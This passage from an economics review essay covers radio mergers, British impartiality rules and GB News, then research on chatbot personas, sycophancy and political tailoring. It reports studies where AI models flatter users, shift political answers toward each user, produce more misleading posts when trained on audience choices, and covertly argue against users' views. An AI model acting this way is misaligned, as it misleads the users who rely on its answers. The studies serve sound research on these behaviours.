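The Telecommunications Act of 1996 relaxed limits on how many radio stations one company could own in a local market, and many mergers followed. These mergers let economists test Steiner's argument that one owner with several stations would offer more variety than competing owners would.

In *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (2001), the economists Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel found that the mergers led to fewer new stations but more formats relative to the number of stations. They also found some evidence that the total number of formats rose. According to an earlier version of the paper, they compared 243 markets in 1993 and 1997, and the standard measure of market concentration rose by almost 65% in major markets between those years. Because a change in the law set off the mergers, this comparison is better evidence of cause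 than one between places that happened to have many owners or few.

Companies apparently used their extra stations to keep competitors out. Stations with the same owner in the same city were more likely than unrelated stations to have similar formats. For example, an owner might run a rock station and a classic rock station, leaving little room for a newcomer between them. In Steiner's model, by contrast, an owner adds a second format only to reach more listeners.

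Sweeting's later study, *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning* (2010), makes the gain in variety less certain. Sweeting found that when a company bought a competing music station, it tended to make the two stations less alike, and their combined audience grew. But the stations also became more like other companies' stations and took listeners from them, so variety in the market as a whole didn't increase.

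Neither study supports the simple view that fewer owners means less variety. They also offer little evidence about provocation, because format labels don't show how crude or partisan a station is. The same talk show can air in hundreds of cities, so a city can gain a talk format without adding a new show to the country's total.

### British impartiality rules and GB News

The British regulator, Ofcom, still requires broadcasters' news and coverage of political controversies to show "due impartiality", which means impartiality appropriate to the subject and the kind of programme. The opinion-led channel GB News has operated under these rules since 2021, with politicians such as Nigel Farage among its presenters.

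GB News won the first of two court cases in February 2025, when the High Court overturned two Ofcom decisions about programmes that Jacob Rees-Mogg had presented while he was a Conservative member of parliament. Tobitt (2025), in *GB News wins Ofcom judicial review*, reports that the judge found an "error of law". Ofcom's code restricted politicians from presenting news programmes, but Ofcom had applied the restriction to news within other kinds of programme.

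Ofcom (2025) accepted the ruling the same day and promised to consult on a rule against politicians presenting news in any type of programme. Two weeks later it withdrew three more findings against the channel. It also dropped six open investigations into politicians who presented programmes, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In October 2026 the government was still "exploring what action to take" about members of parliament who work as presenters (Mortimer, 2026, *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*).

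Ofcom won the second case on December 4, 2026, when the High Court upheld a £100,000 fine against GB News over a programme in which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, answered a studio audience's questions about his government. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) says the channel is considering an appeal. The programme had aired in February 2024, almost three years before the judgment. A penalty this late may do little to change what a channel broadcasts in the meantime.

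The British case shows that a channel with a strong political identity can operate under an impartiality rule. The rule may still have an effect. GB News might be more one-sided without it, and the rule may also restrain other channels that never test its limits. Comparing Britain with the United States can't isolate the rule's effect, because the two countries also differ in their audiences, parties and public broadcasters.

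Critics think Ofcom enforces the rule too weakly. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, describes a parliamentary hearing where an MP put this criticism to Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire. Cheshire replied that two of the critics should "set up a left-wing version of GB News". His suggestion would replace balance within each channel with balance between channels. That would help only people who follow both sides, as in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of newspapers.

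## What changes when one chatbot can show each user a different persona?

A radio station sends one programme to all its listeners, so a host who is rude to please some of them also exposes the rest to the rudeness. A chatbot can be sarcastic with one user and gentle with another at once. In Steiner's model, an owner of several stations could also serve different groups, but needed a separate frequency for each group. A chatbot company can let users choose a persona or infer what each of them likes. Rival companies could then offer much the same product, even though each company's users meet very different personas.

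### Menus, memory and prices

The most visible form of personalisation is a menu of personalities or styles. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT offered eight personalities: default, professional, friendly, candid, quirky, efficient, nerdy and cynical. Anthropic had added writing styles to Claude a year earlier, including concise, explanatory and formal. Microsoft gave Copilot a "real talk" style that pushes back against the user, and Google lets people write instructions for their own versions of Gemini, called Gems. In July 2025 xAI gave Grok animated companions, one of them openly flirtatious. Companies often revise these options, so they may be different at the end of 2026.

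Most of these settings change tone. Grok's flirtatious companion also changed how permissive the chatbot was, but none of the menus offered a choice of political slant. If slant varies between users, it is because the chatbot adapts to them without being asked. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many consumer chatbots can do this because they remember earlier conversations and can profile users from sources such as browser history.

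Personalisation can also remove the differences between products that let sellers charge more. Suppose that two companies can each match every user's taste exactly. Every user then finds the two products equally good, so the companies compete on price alone and earn no profit, like two sellers at the centre of the line. Users pay the same low prices as in that case, but each gets a persona that fits their taste instead of the same one as everyone else.

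Companies would have good reason to avoid that outcome. They could make a chatbot's memory hard to move, so that a user who has spent a year teaching it their tastes would lose that work by switching. They could also offer different ranges of personas. A company that refuses to produce erotica at any setting is still distinguishable from one that allows it, however well both adapt their tone.

### How a better model can leave users worse off

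*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes platforms that can't personalise, so each picks one model from a shared pool and shows it to everybody. In the paper's example, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users, who rate the models as follows.

| | Group A's rating | Group B's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |
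| Model 3 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.840 |

Users choose the platform whose model they rate higher, and split evenly if both platforms have the same model. A platform's earnings equal its share of all users multiplied by their rating, so satisfied users are worth more. If one platform has model 1 and the other has model 2, group A, which is half of all users, chooses the first and rates its model 0.90, so that platform earns 0.45. Group B, the other half, chooses the second and rates its model 0.80, so that platform earns 0.40.

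An arrangement is stable if neither platform would earn more by switching while the other stays put. The next table shows whether each pair is stable, first with only models 1 and 2 available and then with model 3 added.

| Models on the two platforms | Earnings | Best switch with models 1 and 2 only | Best switch once model 3 exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.313 each | Either moves to 2 and earns 0.40 | Either moves to 3 and earns 0.84 |
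| 1 and 2 | 0.45 and 0.40 | None: moving from 1 to 2 earns 0.413, and from 2 to 1 earns 0.313 | The platform with 2 moves to 3 and earns 0.84 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.413 each | Either moves to 1 and earns 0.45 | Either moves to 3 and earns 0.455 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 and 0.84 | Not available | The platform with 1 moves to 3 and earns 0.42 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 and 0.455 | Not available | The platform with 2 moves to 3 and earns 0.42 |
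| 3 and 3 | 0.42 each | Not available | None: moving to 2 earns 0.40, and moving to 1 earns nothing |

When only two models exist, the platforms choose different ones, and the average user's rating of the platform they use is 0.85. Once model 3 exists, both platforms choose it and the average falls to 0.84. Group A gains 0.01, but group B loses 0.03 because neither platform offers model 2 any more. Users would do best if one platform had model 2 and the other had model 3, for an average of 0.855. That arrangement doesn't last because the platform with model 2 can earn slightly more by switching to model 3.

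The result in this example is sensitive to the sizes of the user groups. If group B made up 53% of users instead of 50%, a platform could earn more from model 2 than from sharing the market for model 3. The platforms would stay different, and the new model would make users better off. The result also depends on platforms earning more from satisfied users. A platform that earned the same amount from every user would have half the market with either model 2 or model 3, so it would have no reason to abandon model 2.

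Wei and colleagues also tried the game with four real language models, replacing users' ratings with published test scores in coding, mathematics and following instructions. With three platforms, all chose the same model for one mix of users, but two models remained in use for each of two other mixes. The game therefore predicts sameness in some markets and variety in others, depending on the mix of users. Because the scores measure ability, the test provides little evidence about tone or slant.

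Wei and colleagues suggest, but don't solve, an extension in which each platform offers several models and gives each user the one they like best. Their example is easy to work out if extra models cost nothing. When both platforms have only model 3, a platform that adds model 2 wins all of group B, keeps half of group A and raises its earnings from 0.42 to about 0.63. Its rival then has to add model 2 as well. Both end up offering the same models, group A uses model 3, group B uses model 2, and the average rating reaches 0.855.

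A comparison of the two platforms' menus would show complete convergence, although their users had divided into two groups. If model 2 were the more provocative one, competition would have made it available on both platforms without imposing it on group A. This is the strongest economic argument that personalisation can satisfy users who want provocation with little harm to everyone else. The argument assumes that a company can tell which group a user belongs to, and that giving users what they rate highly is good for them.

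### When being different pays

Competition favours variety more strongly in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024). The competitors are people, such as illustrators and copywriters, who use AI tools to make things, and each earns less when others make the same thing.

Suppose two illustrators can each draw either a dragon, which sells for 3, or a lighthouse, which sells for 2. If both draw the same thing, they split the money. An illustrator with no competitor would always draw the dragon. But if both always drew dragons, each would earn 1.5, and either could earn 2 by switching to a lighthouse. They reach a balance when each draws a dragon four times in five, because either drawing then earns 1.8 on average and neither illustrator gains by switching.

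More buyers would find what they wanted if each illustrator drew a dragon only three times in five, and the expected value of the demand met would rise from 3.6 to 3.8. Raghavan proves that, for any number of competitors and products in the model, adding competitors increases variety but still leaves less of it than would be best.

Competition can also change which AI tool is best. Raghavan had small language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and lose points for giving the same answer as someone else. For a player with no opponents, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. With enough opponents, Phi-3.5 did better because it could draw on a wider range of valid answers. A developer can therefore win users with a tool that scores worse on a standard test, by filling a niche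 that other tools don't serve. Raghavan's example is a visual or linguistic style that most people don't want.

The two papers differ mainly in what people do when their favourite is missing. In Raghavan's example, buyers who want a lighthouse won't accept a dragon, so someone can always earn money by serving a neglected taste. In the other example, Group B is fairly happy to use model 3 when model 2 disappears. Steiner and Beebe disagreed on the same point about radio and television audiences. Someone who needs help with a spreadsheet will probably tolerate a persona they find dull, while someone looking for a companion may not. Competition should therefore produce more variety among companion chatbots than among office assistants, though neither paper tests this.

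### How private answers can help users

Collina and colleagues ask whether tailoring, besides matching tastes, also helps users get honest information from companies that would rather steer them. In their model, users care only about making good decisions, and each picks the chatbot that helps most. The companies care about what users do, such as which product they buy or which candidate they vote for.

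Suppose Ann and Ben each want to find the best of 20 pension funds, and two companies each run a chatbot that can identify the best one. Company 1 earns 1 if Ann finds the best fund and 2 if Ben gives up. Company 2 earns 1 if Ben finds it and 2 if Ann gives up. Without help, both users give up, since picking one of the 20 funds at random is worse than keeping their current funds.

If each chatbot has to treat everyone alike, neither company reveals which fund is best, because each earns 2 by staying quiet and would earn only 1 by telling both users. If the companies can answer each user privately, company 1 tells Ann, because that earns it an extra 1 without informing Ben. Company 2 tells Ben for the same reason. Both users now find the best fund, and each company earns 1 instead of 2 because neither can stop the other from speaking.

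Collina and colleagues prove more generally that, with personalisation, every user does about as well as they would with a chatbot built entirely in that user's interest, using information the companies share. Without personalisation, users may learn nothing useful. The guarantee still holds if a new user with unusual preferences joins the market, while the guarantees they find for chatbots that treat everyone alike can fail.

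The central assumption is that each user's interests can be approximated by combining what different companies want from that user. No single company has to share Ann's interests, but if none of them gained anything when she found the best fund, competition wouldn't help her. Collina and colleagues compared American political groups' survey answers with those of language models, and found that combinations of models matched the groups fairly well, some better than others. This suggests the assumption is plausible for opinions, but it doesn't show that the companies behind those models have the required incentives.

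The theorem also assumes that users can tell which chatbot serves them best, which they seldom can on political questions. And it assumes that users get no pleasure from agreement, so it doesn't cover people who want to hear that they are right. The same private channel makes it easier to give those people a slant that no company would want to publish to everyone.

### Flattery for users who want the truth

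A company can also gain from sycophancy when users want only accurate answers. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, trace this to many people's habit of accepting answers they expected and looking more closely at ones that surprise them.

In one model, a company advertises how reliable its chatbot is, but the chatbot may be less reliable than advertised on the user's topic. The user can only judge its reliability from the answers. Users who lose confidence will leave, so the company wants each answer to look as if it came from a chatbot as reliable as advertised.

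Suppose a user believes a treatment helps 40 patients in 100, and the evidence the chatbot has seen points to 60. A sensible estimate lies between the two, and is closer to 60 when the evidence is more reliable. A chatbot as good as advertised might say 58, while one with weaker evidence should honestly say 50. An answer close to the user's belief is a sign of a weak chatbot, so the company has a reason to make a weaker one exaggerate.

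This reverses Gentzkow and Shapiro's result, in which outlets confirm readers' beliefs to look accurate. Their outlets choose between two possible answers, and the one readers expect is more often right. Here the answer is a number, and better evidence justifies giving one further from what readers expect.

If the user never checks, the company's best policy in this example is to report about 53 instead of 50. If the user checks every answer against the truth, exaggeration becomes riskier because an exaggerated number tends to be further from the truth. The best report then falls to about 50.7, which is still a slight exaggeration. Checking at a constant rate never makes either honesty or sycophancy the best policy.

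Sycophancy appears when the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones. Any check hurts the weaker chatbot on average, so the company gains by giving answers that users seldom check. The chatbot might report 46, which is nearer to the user's 40 than the evidence warrants. The company has this incentive even though the user doesn't reward agreement, because disagreement is more likely to expose the chatbot's weakness.

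If this is right, a company that stopped training on thumbs-up ratings would remove one cause of sycophancy but leave another. Cheng and Reshidi also predict that sycophancy will vary by topic. It disappears where a chatbot is nearly as reliable as advertised and where it knows almost nothing. As advertised reliability approaches perfection, sycophancy spreads to almost all the answers that users would check more if they found them more surprising. Better mathematics scores could therefore lead to more flattery about nutrition or tax by raising the chatbot's advertised reliability.

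The argument is entirely theoretical. It takes users' checking habits as given and assumes that users know how the company has set its chatbot to report, which few real users do. The theory also concerns answers that move towards a user's belief, so it doesn't explain why a chatbot would praise a bad poem. One experiment could test the theory by attaching an automatic fact-check to a random sample of replies, so that surprising answers are no more likely to be checked than others. The theory predicts that if companies then retrained their chatbots for those conditions, the chatbots would become less sycophantic, even if users enjoyed agreement as much as before.

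### What happens when companies train for an audience

Companies don't need to devise such a strategy themselves, because training a model on an audience's choices can produce one. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small language models, Qwen and Llama. Each model wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for candidates and social media posts about news articles. Another language model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages and chose one.

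El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. The table gives the results for one version of the training, in which the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. An untrained model would win half its contests against itself, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before training | After training |
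|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

El and Zou describe the best-known result, in the first row, as a 7.5% increase in engagement alongside a 188.6% increase in disinformation. The first figure is the 7.5 percentage points by which Qwen's win rate exceeded 50%. The second is the rise in the share of posts containing disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8%, so more than 95% of posts still contained none. Under the same training, Llama became more popular and its disinformation fell by 28.9%. Competition for attention therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful.

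Campaign messages also became more provocative. The share containing populist rhetoric, such as attacks on "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution", rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. These increases are modest, but the audience's choices produced them even though El and Zou hadn't asked for populism and had told the models to stay truthful.

A simulated audience can show that such a shift is possible. Researchers can repeat the experiment thousands of times, hold everything but the training constant, and observe behaviour that would be unethical to try on real voters. But a simulation can't show how large the shift would be in a real market, because the training may only have found what one language model rates highly. El and Zou checked this for one task, in which people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained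 model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the simulated result. They ran no such check on the social media posts, which produced the striking figure.

The simulated audience also chose between two messages only once. Real users may later discover that a post was false, stop trusting its author or complain to an advertiser. Those reactions could restrain a company, though talk radio's history suggests that they can take years. The experiment did not compare strong and weak competition either. A company with no rivals could train on its users' choices in the same way if it earned money from their attention.

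### Do chatbots change their political answers for different users?

The best evidence that existing models tailor their answers to the user comes from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026). In July 2026 the political scientist Joan Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six models. In most of them, the user revealed an opinion through small talk, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The scripts were identical except for the user's views, so any consistent difference in the answers came from those views.

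Two language models scored each answer on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Answers that described both sides without choosing one counted as refusals.

| Model | Answers that refused to take a position on abortion | Lowest and highest average position, across users with different views |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
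| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | Mostly moderate, from very few answers |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and shifted its position towards the user's, telling strong liberals that abortion should be legal in almost all cases and offering strong conservatives a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Grok shifted its position towards that of conservative users but gave liberals answers near the middle. Apart from GPT-5.5, the models took positions so rarely that their average positions are uncertain.

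The models don't adapt on every subject. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who had expressed sympathy for the Nazi period. On climate change, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics and believers almost identical answers in line with the scientific evidence. Gemma did too when it answered, but it refused sceptics about half the time. Grok scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the evidence when it had no information about the user, but 6.8 with strong sceptics. When Timoneda asked about pineapple on pizza, every model moved towards the user's taste. Since all six can adapt to a user's opinions, the way companies have trained or instructed them must be what limits this on other subjects.

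Grok's adjustment to the user also carried over from one subject to another. After a conversation about abortion, its answers on gun control leaned towards the side that usually goes with the user's view of abortion, although the user hadn't mentioned guns. None of the other models did this.

Averaging across users would hide most of these differences. If a researcher scores refusals as 5, a model that refuses everyone and a model that agrees with everyone can both look centrist. Timoneda had put the same abortion questions to Grok 3 in February 2026. Scored this way, the two models' averages were close, at 5.1 for Grok 3 and 4.7 for Grok 4.3. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, it averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with the same kind of user. To test fairly whether chatbots are converging on slant, researchers therefore need to ask each question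 as several different users.

The audit covers models rather than the complete products most people use. Timoneda reached three through their developers' APIs and ran the other three locally, without the system prompts that companies add to their own apps. Google's model was Gemma, which anyone can download, not Gemini. The companies may have changed their models since July. The users were also unusually persistent, since most people don't state their politics over several messages and then demand an answer three times.

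Tailoring a chatbot's persona to each user weakens one of the remedies for slanted news. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a person who reads two papers with opposite slants can piece together the facts. A conservative who asks the same question of two chatbots that both lean towards the user's views may get two conservative answers and take the second as independent confirmation of the first. The user cannot see what either chatbot tells a liberal.

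## What do chatbot users reward?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that users who could keep or change their chatbot were slightly less likely to keep the more sycophantic one. Other experiments found that users also dislike a chatbot that flatters them less than usual. Competition may therefore keep personas moderately flattering rather than make them increasingly sycophantic.

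### When a chatbot flatters more than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. In one, the participant had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent would be doubled, but it had a one-in-ten chance of getting lost. Other decisions concerned savings, taxes, company earnings and support for a policy.

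Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The ordinary chatbot had a prompt that imitated products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one had the same prompt plus an instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. Both were sycophantic to some degree, since 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments and 77% of the other's supported the user's leaning.

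After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and chose whether to keep it or switch to a different one for a later task. The choice took effect for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone a small reason to answer honestly. On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to keep it, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

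The quality of the underlying model mattered more. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o, released in 2024, and half used the newer GPT-5.2. Participants did not know which model they had, but they were 5.6 points more likely to keep GPT-5.2, nearly four times the effect of the extra flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether companies are making their models more sycophantic. They sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but none was as one-sided as the deliberately sycophantic chatbot, and one-sidedness showed no upward trend after 2024. Companies could easily add flattery with a line in a prompt. Because they haven't, Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best.

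Their experiment doesn't fully support that reading, because it tested more flattery than usual but never less. Users who dislike an increase might welcome a reduction. The choice was also a weak imitation of a market, because it had only a 1% chance of affecting one short conversation. The comparison of models used only first replies, so it would miss any flattery that builds up as a chatbot learns more about a user.

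The experiment suggests why extra flattery might bring a company little. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar decisions, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted the reverse. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect in either direction. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people allow for the flattery they expect. If so, extra flattery would sway them only until they noticed it. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The ordinary chatbot brought decisions together more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

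### When a chatbot flatters less than usual

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested both directions by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. They instructed the "objective" persona to judge claims on their merits and to keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They gave the ordinary persona no special instructions, and instructed the other two to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

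Naveed and Fain first measured how each persona behaved. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. In another, the persona read two accounts of the same quarrel, one from each side, and the researchers counted how often it told both narrators that they weren't to blame. Then 200 people each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one persona and rated that persona on five-point scales.

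| Persona | Correct answers after the user argued back | Told both sides of a quarrel they weren't to blame | Respect rating, compared with objective | Satisfaction rating, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 19% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 60% | 25% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 41% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 63% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

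People liked the objective persona least, and they trusted it less than the ordinary one. Flattery beyond the ordinary level produced no measurable gain, but with about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a small one.

The strongly sycophantic persona abandoned almost every correct answer under pressure, yet people were about as satisfied with it as with the ordinary one. The accuracy tests used different questions from the conversations people rated, so they weren't knowingly choosing falsehood. A chatbot can agree with everything a user says about banning single-use plastics without making an obvious mistake, which makes its unreliability hard to see.

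It isn't clear what people disliked about the objective persona. Its instructions changed its manner as well as how often it agreed, so a chatbot that disagreed warmly might have done better. People also lost confidence in their opinions more often after talking to it, in 14% of discussions compared with 4% for the ordinary persona. On average, though, confidence rose, with no clear difference between the personas. Occasional doubts could benefit users but lower the ratings they give.

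### Why the experiments disagree about flattery

The strongest evidence that people like sycophancy comes from advice about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people were surer that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot. They still trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and preferred it.

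This seems to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann, but the two teams compared different things. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Cheng and colleagues used a chatbot instructed not to be sycophantic as the alternative, whereas their own study started with an agreeable chatbot and added more flattery. If people's liking rises as a chatbot goes from critical to fairly agreeable, then levels off or falls, that would explain why Cheng and colleagues found a preference for flattery while Conlon and Schwardmann found a slight dislike of it. Naveed and Fain's ratings roughly follow this pattern.

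The most popular level of flattery should also depend on the task. Someone who misjudges a tax bill in the experiment loses a bonus, while someone who wrongly blames a friend for a quarrel may never find out. People probably want more support with the quarrel, so they should prefer more flattery from a companion than from an accounting assistant.

The outcomes also differ in how strong they are as evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded a choice with a small consequence, while the other two teams relied mostly on what people said about the chatbot. None of these experiments observed anyone leaving a product they normally used.

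If most users prefer a moderate amount of flattery, rivals should converge on that amount, and the data on the 102 models are consistent with this. Training on similar human ratings could also produce the same convergence without competition. The preference would also make sycophancy hard to remove, because a company that switched to the objective persona alone would have less satisfied users, who might not notice the gain in accuracy. Flattery could also benefit companies for a reason unrelated to taste, if users check answers less when they agree with them, as Cheng and Reshidi's theory assumes.

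### Two protests over GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o more flattering, after users complained about it. Users in a small trial had liked the update, so the trial didn't predict the complaints. People may enjoy praise at first but tire of it with longer use, or the users who complained may not have been the ones who liked it. The public record consists of complaints and OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't show whether people used ChatGPT less.

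On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days and then made GPT-5 warmer. It retired GPT-4o again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still several hundred thousand people.

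The protests don't show that the average user preferred GPT-4o. In Conlon and Schwardmann's blind comparison, people preferred a later version of GPT-5. But a three-minute conversation about savings can't measure attachment to a persona someone has talked to for months. OpenAI restored the old model only for subscribers, which fits the economic argument that direct payment helps small, devoted audiences.

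Users also disagreed about which model flattered people. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, all from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. One user complained that GPT-5 agreed with everything and fed their health anxiety. Another said GPT-4o had convinced people that they were geniuses. A third remembered GPT-4o as objective in April and too agreeable from May, although OpenAI had released and withdrawn the flattering update in April.

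Many of these users found the praise irritating, especially when it delayed the answer. But some who were isolated or coping with trauma sought affirmation and said it helped them. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so the posts are weak evidence of how common either view is. They do show that tastes differ, so a company could offer one group a warmer persona and another a more critical one.

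### Politeness, humour and boredom

Researchers have rarely tested openly abusive chatbots on users. The closest recent experiment on tone is *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), in which a chatbot tried to talk 158 people out of a bad decision. Participants imagined, for example, that they had high blood pressure and were about to order a large fast-food meal. One version bluntly told them what they should and shouldn't do. A polite version asked whether they had considered something lighter. A third let a criticism slip and then corrected itself. In another scenario, for example, it said "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean" before recommending a watering can.

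| Style | Anger | Surprise | Persuasiveness | Answers in which people said they would change their decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 11% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 1.87 | 3.44 | 33% |
| Slips and corrections | 2.39 | 2.52 | 3.00 | 22% |

The first three columns show average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more of the quality. The polite chatbot angered people least and persuaded them most, but several called it bland or forgettable. Some people said the version with slips was like a sarcastic friend and enjoyed being teased. Others found it rude, and a few doubted that something so hesitant could be reliable.

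Cox and colleagues describe a trade-off between politeness and engagement, but their evidence on engagement is weak. People rated the three styles about the same on how much the message caught their attention and made them think. The claim rests on surprise ratings and written comments, and nobody measured whether people would come back. Each person also saw only one corrective remark per scenario, so the study can't show whether a joke that worked once would become annoying with repetition.

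Even so, the results differ from those on televised rudeness. Viewers of Mutz and Reeves's rude debate enjoyed watching two politicians insult each other, whereas a blunt chatbot criticizes the person using it. Some participants said they wanted to do the opposite of what it advised. A persona that mocks other people might entertain users who would resent being mocked themselves.

Earlier evidence suggests that most people want a mild personality at work. For *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024) gave 327 employees of a large American technology company a chatbot with sliders for formality, empathy, humour, sociability and how human it seemed. Employees chose settings for seven uses, including coding, customer service and gaming. Average preferences for most traits were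 near the middle of the scale. People wanted more formality for coding and customer service, and more empathy and sociability for wellbeing and gaming.

A preference for the middle would push companies toward similar personas, as in the models with fixed prices. But the average would also fall in the middle if half the group wanted no jokes and half wanted constant jokes. The chatbots couldn't do real work, so employees had to imagine how a trait would feel during a task. The highest humour setting meant elaborate puns, which is far from a persona designed to shock. The differences between uses are more informative, and suggest that a general assistant would please more people by changing its tone with the task than by having one strong personality throughout.

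### Do people want a chatbot that takes their side?

People like political answers that support their own view, but most will also accept one that doesn't. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers to questions about 20 disputed issues, such as gun control and immigration. They took many of the questions from Reddit, including angry and leading ones. For each question, they collected the usual answers of five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and included a sentence on the trade-offs. Participants stated their own position before rating an answer and didn't know which model had written it.

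| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude's usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini's usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama's usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

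On a scale from 0 to 1, each side's approval of a balanced answer was about 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer written for that side, a drop of less than 10%. Conservatives liked the balanced answer more than any model's usual answer, and liberals liked it nearly as much as the usual answer they liked best. By giving balanced answers, these companies could have gained approval from conservatives while losing little from liberals. They have since released newer models, whose usual answers may differ.

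Including the other side lowered approval much more on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% for answers on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% for answers on cutting police budgets. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying the question didn't have two sides. A chatbot company that wanted a partisan audience would find more demand for one-sided answers on abortion than on most of the other subjects.

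A company with half its users on each side would average 0.61 approval with conservative answers and about 0.69 with balanced ones. If a rival offered each side the answers it prefers, a conservative could gain 0.06 by switching, but only in political conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis in which politics, public policy and social issues came up in 5.75% of American conversations with Claude. If every conversation counted equally, slanting answers toward a user's politics would raise that user's average approval by less than 0.004, which a small advantage in accuracy would easily outweigh.

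Some conversations may matter more than others. One answer about abortion could convince someone that a company despises people like them, and they might then distrust its chatbot's help with everything else. Stray and colleagues measured reactions to single answers, so they couldn't observe a reputation forming.

### What covert persuasion costs a company

An owner might want a chatbot to change users' minds rather than please them. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service to see what that would achieve and how users would react. They recruited registered voters in three states, who used it for four weeks. They then assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions for another eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

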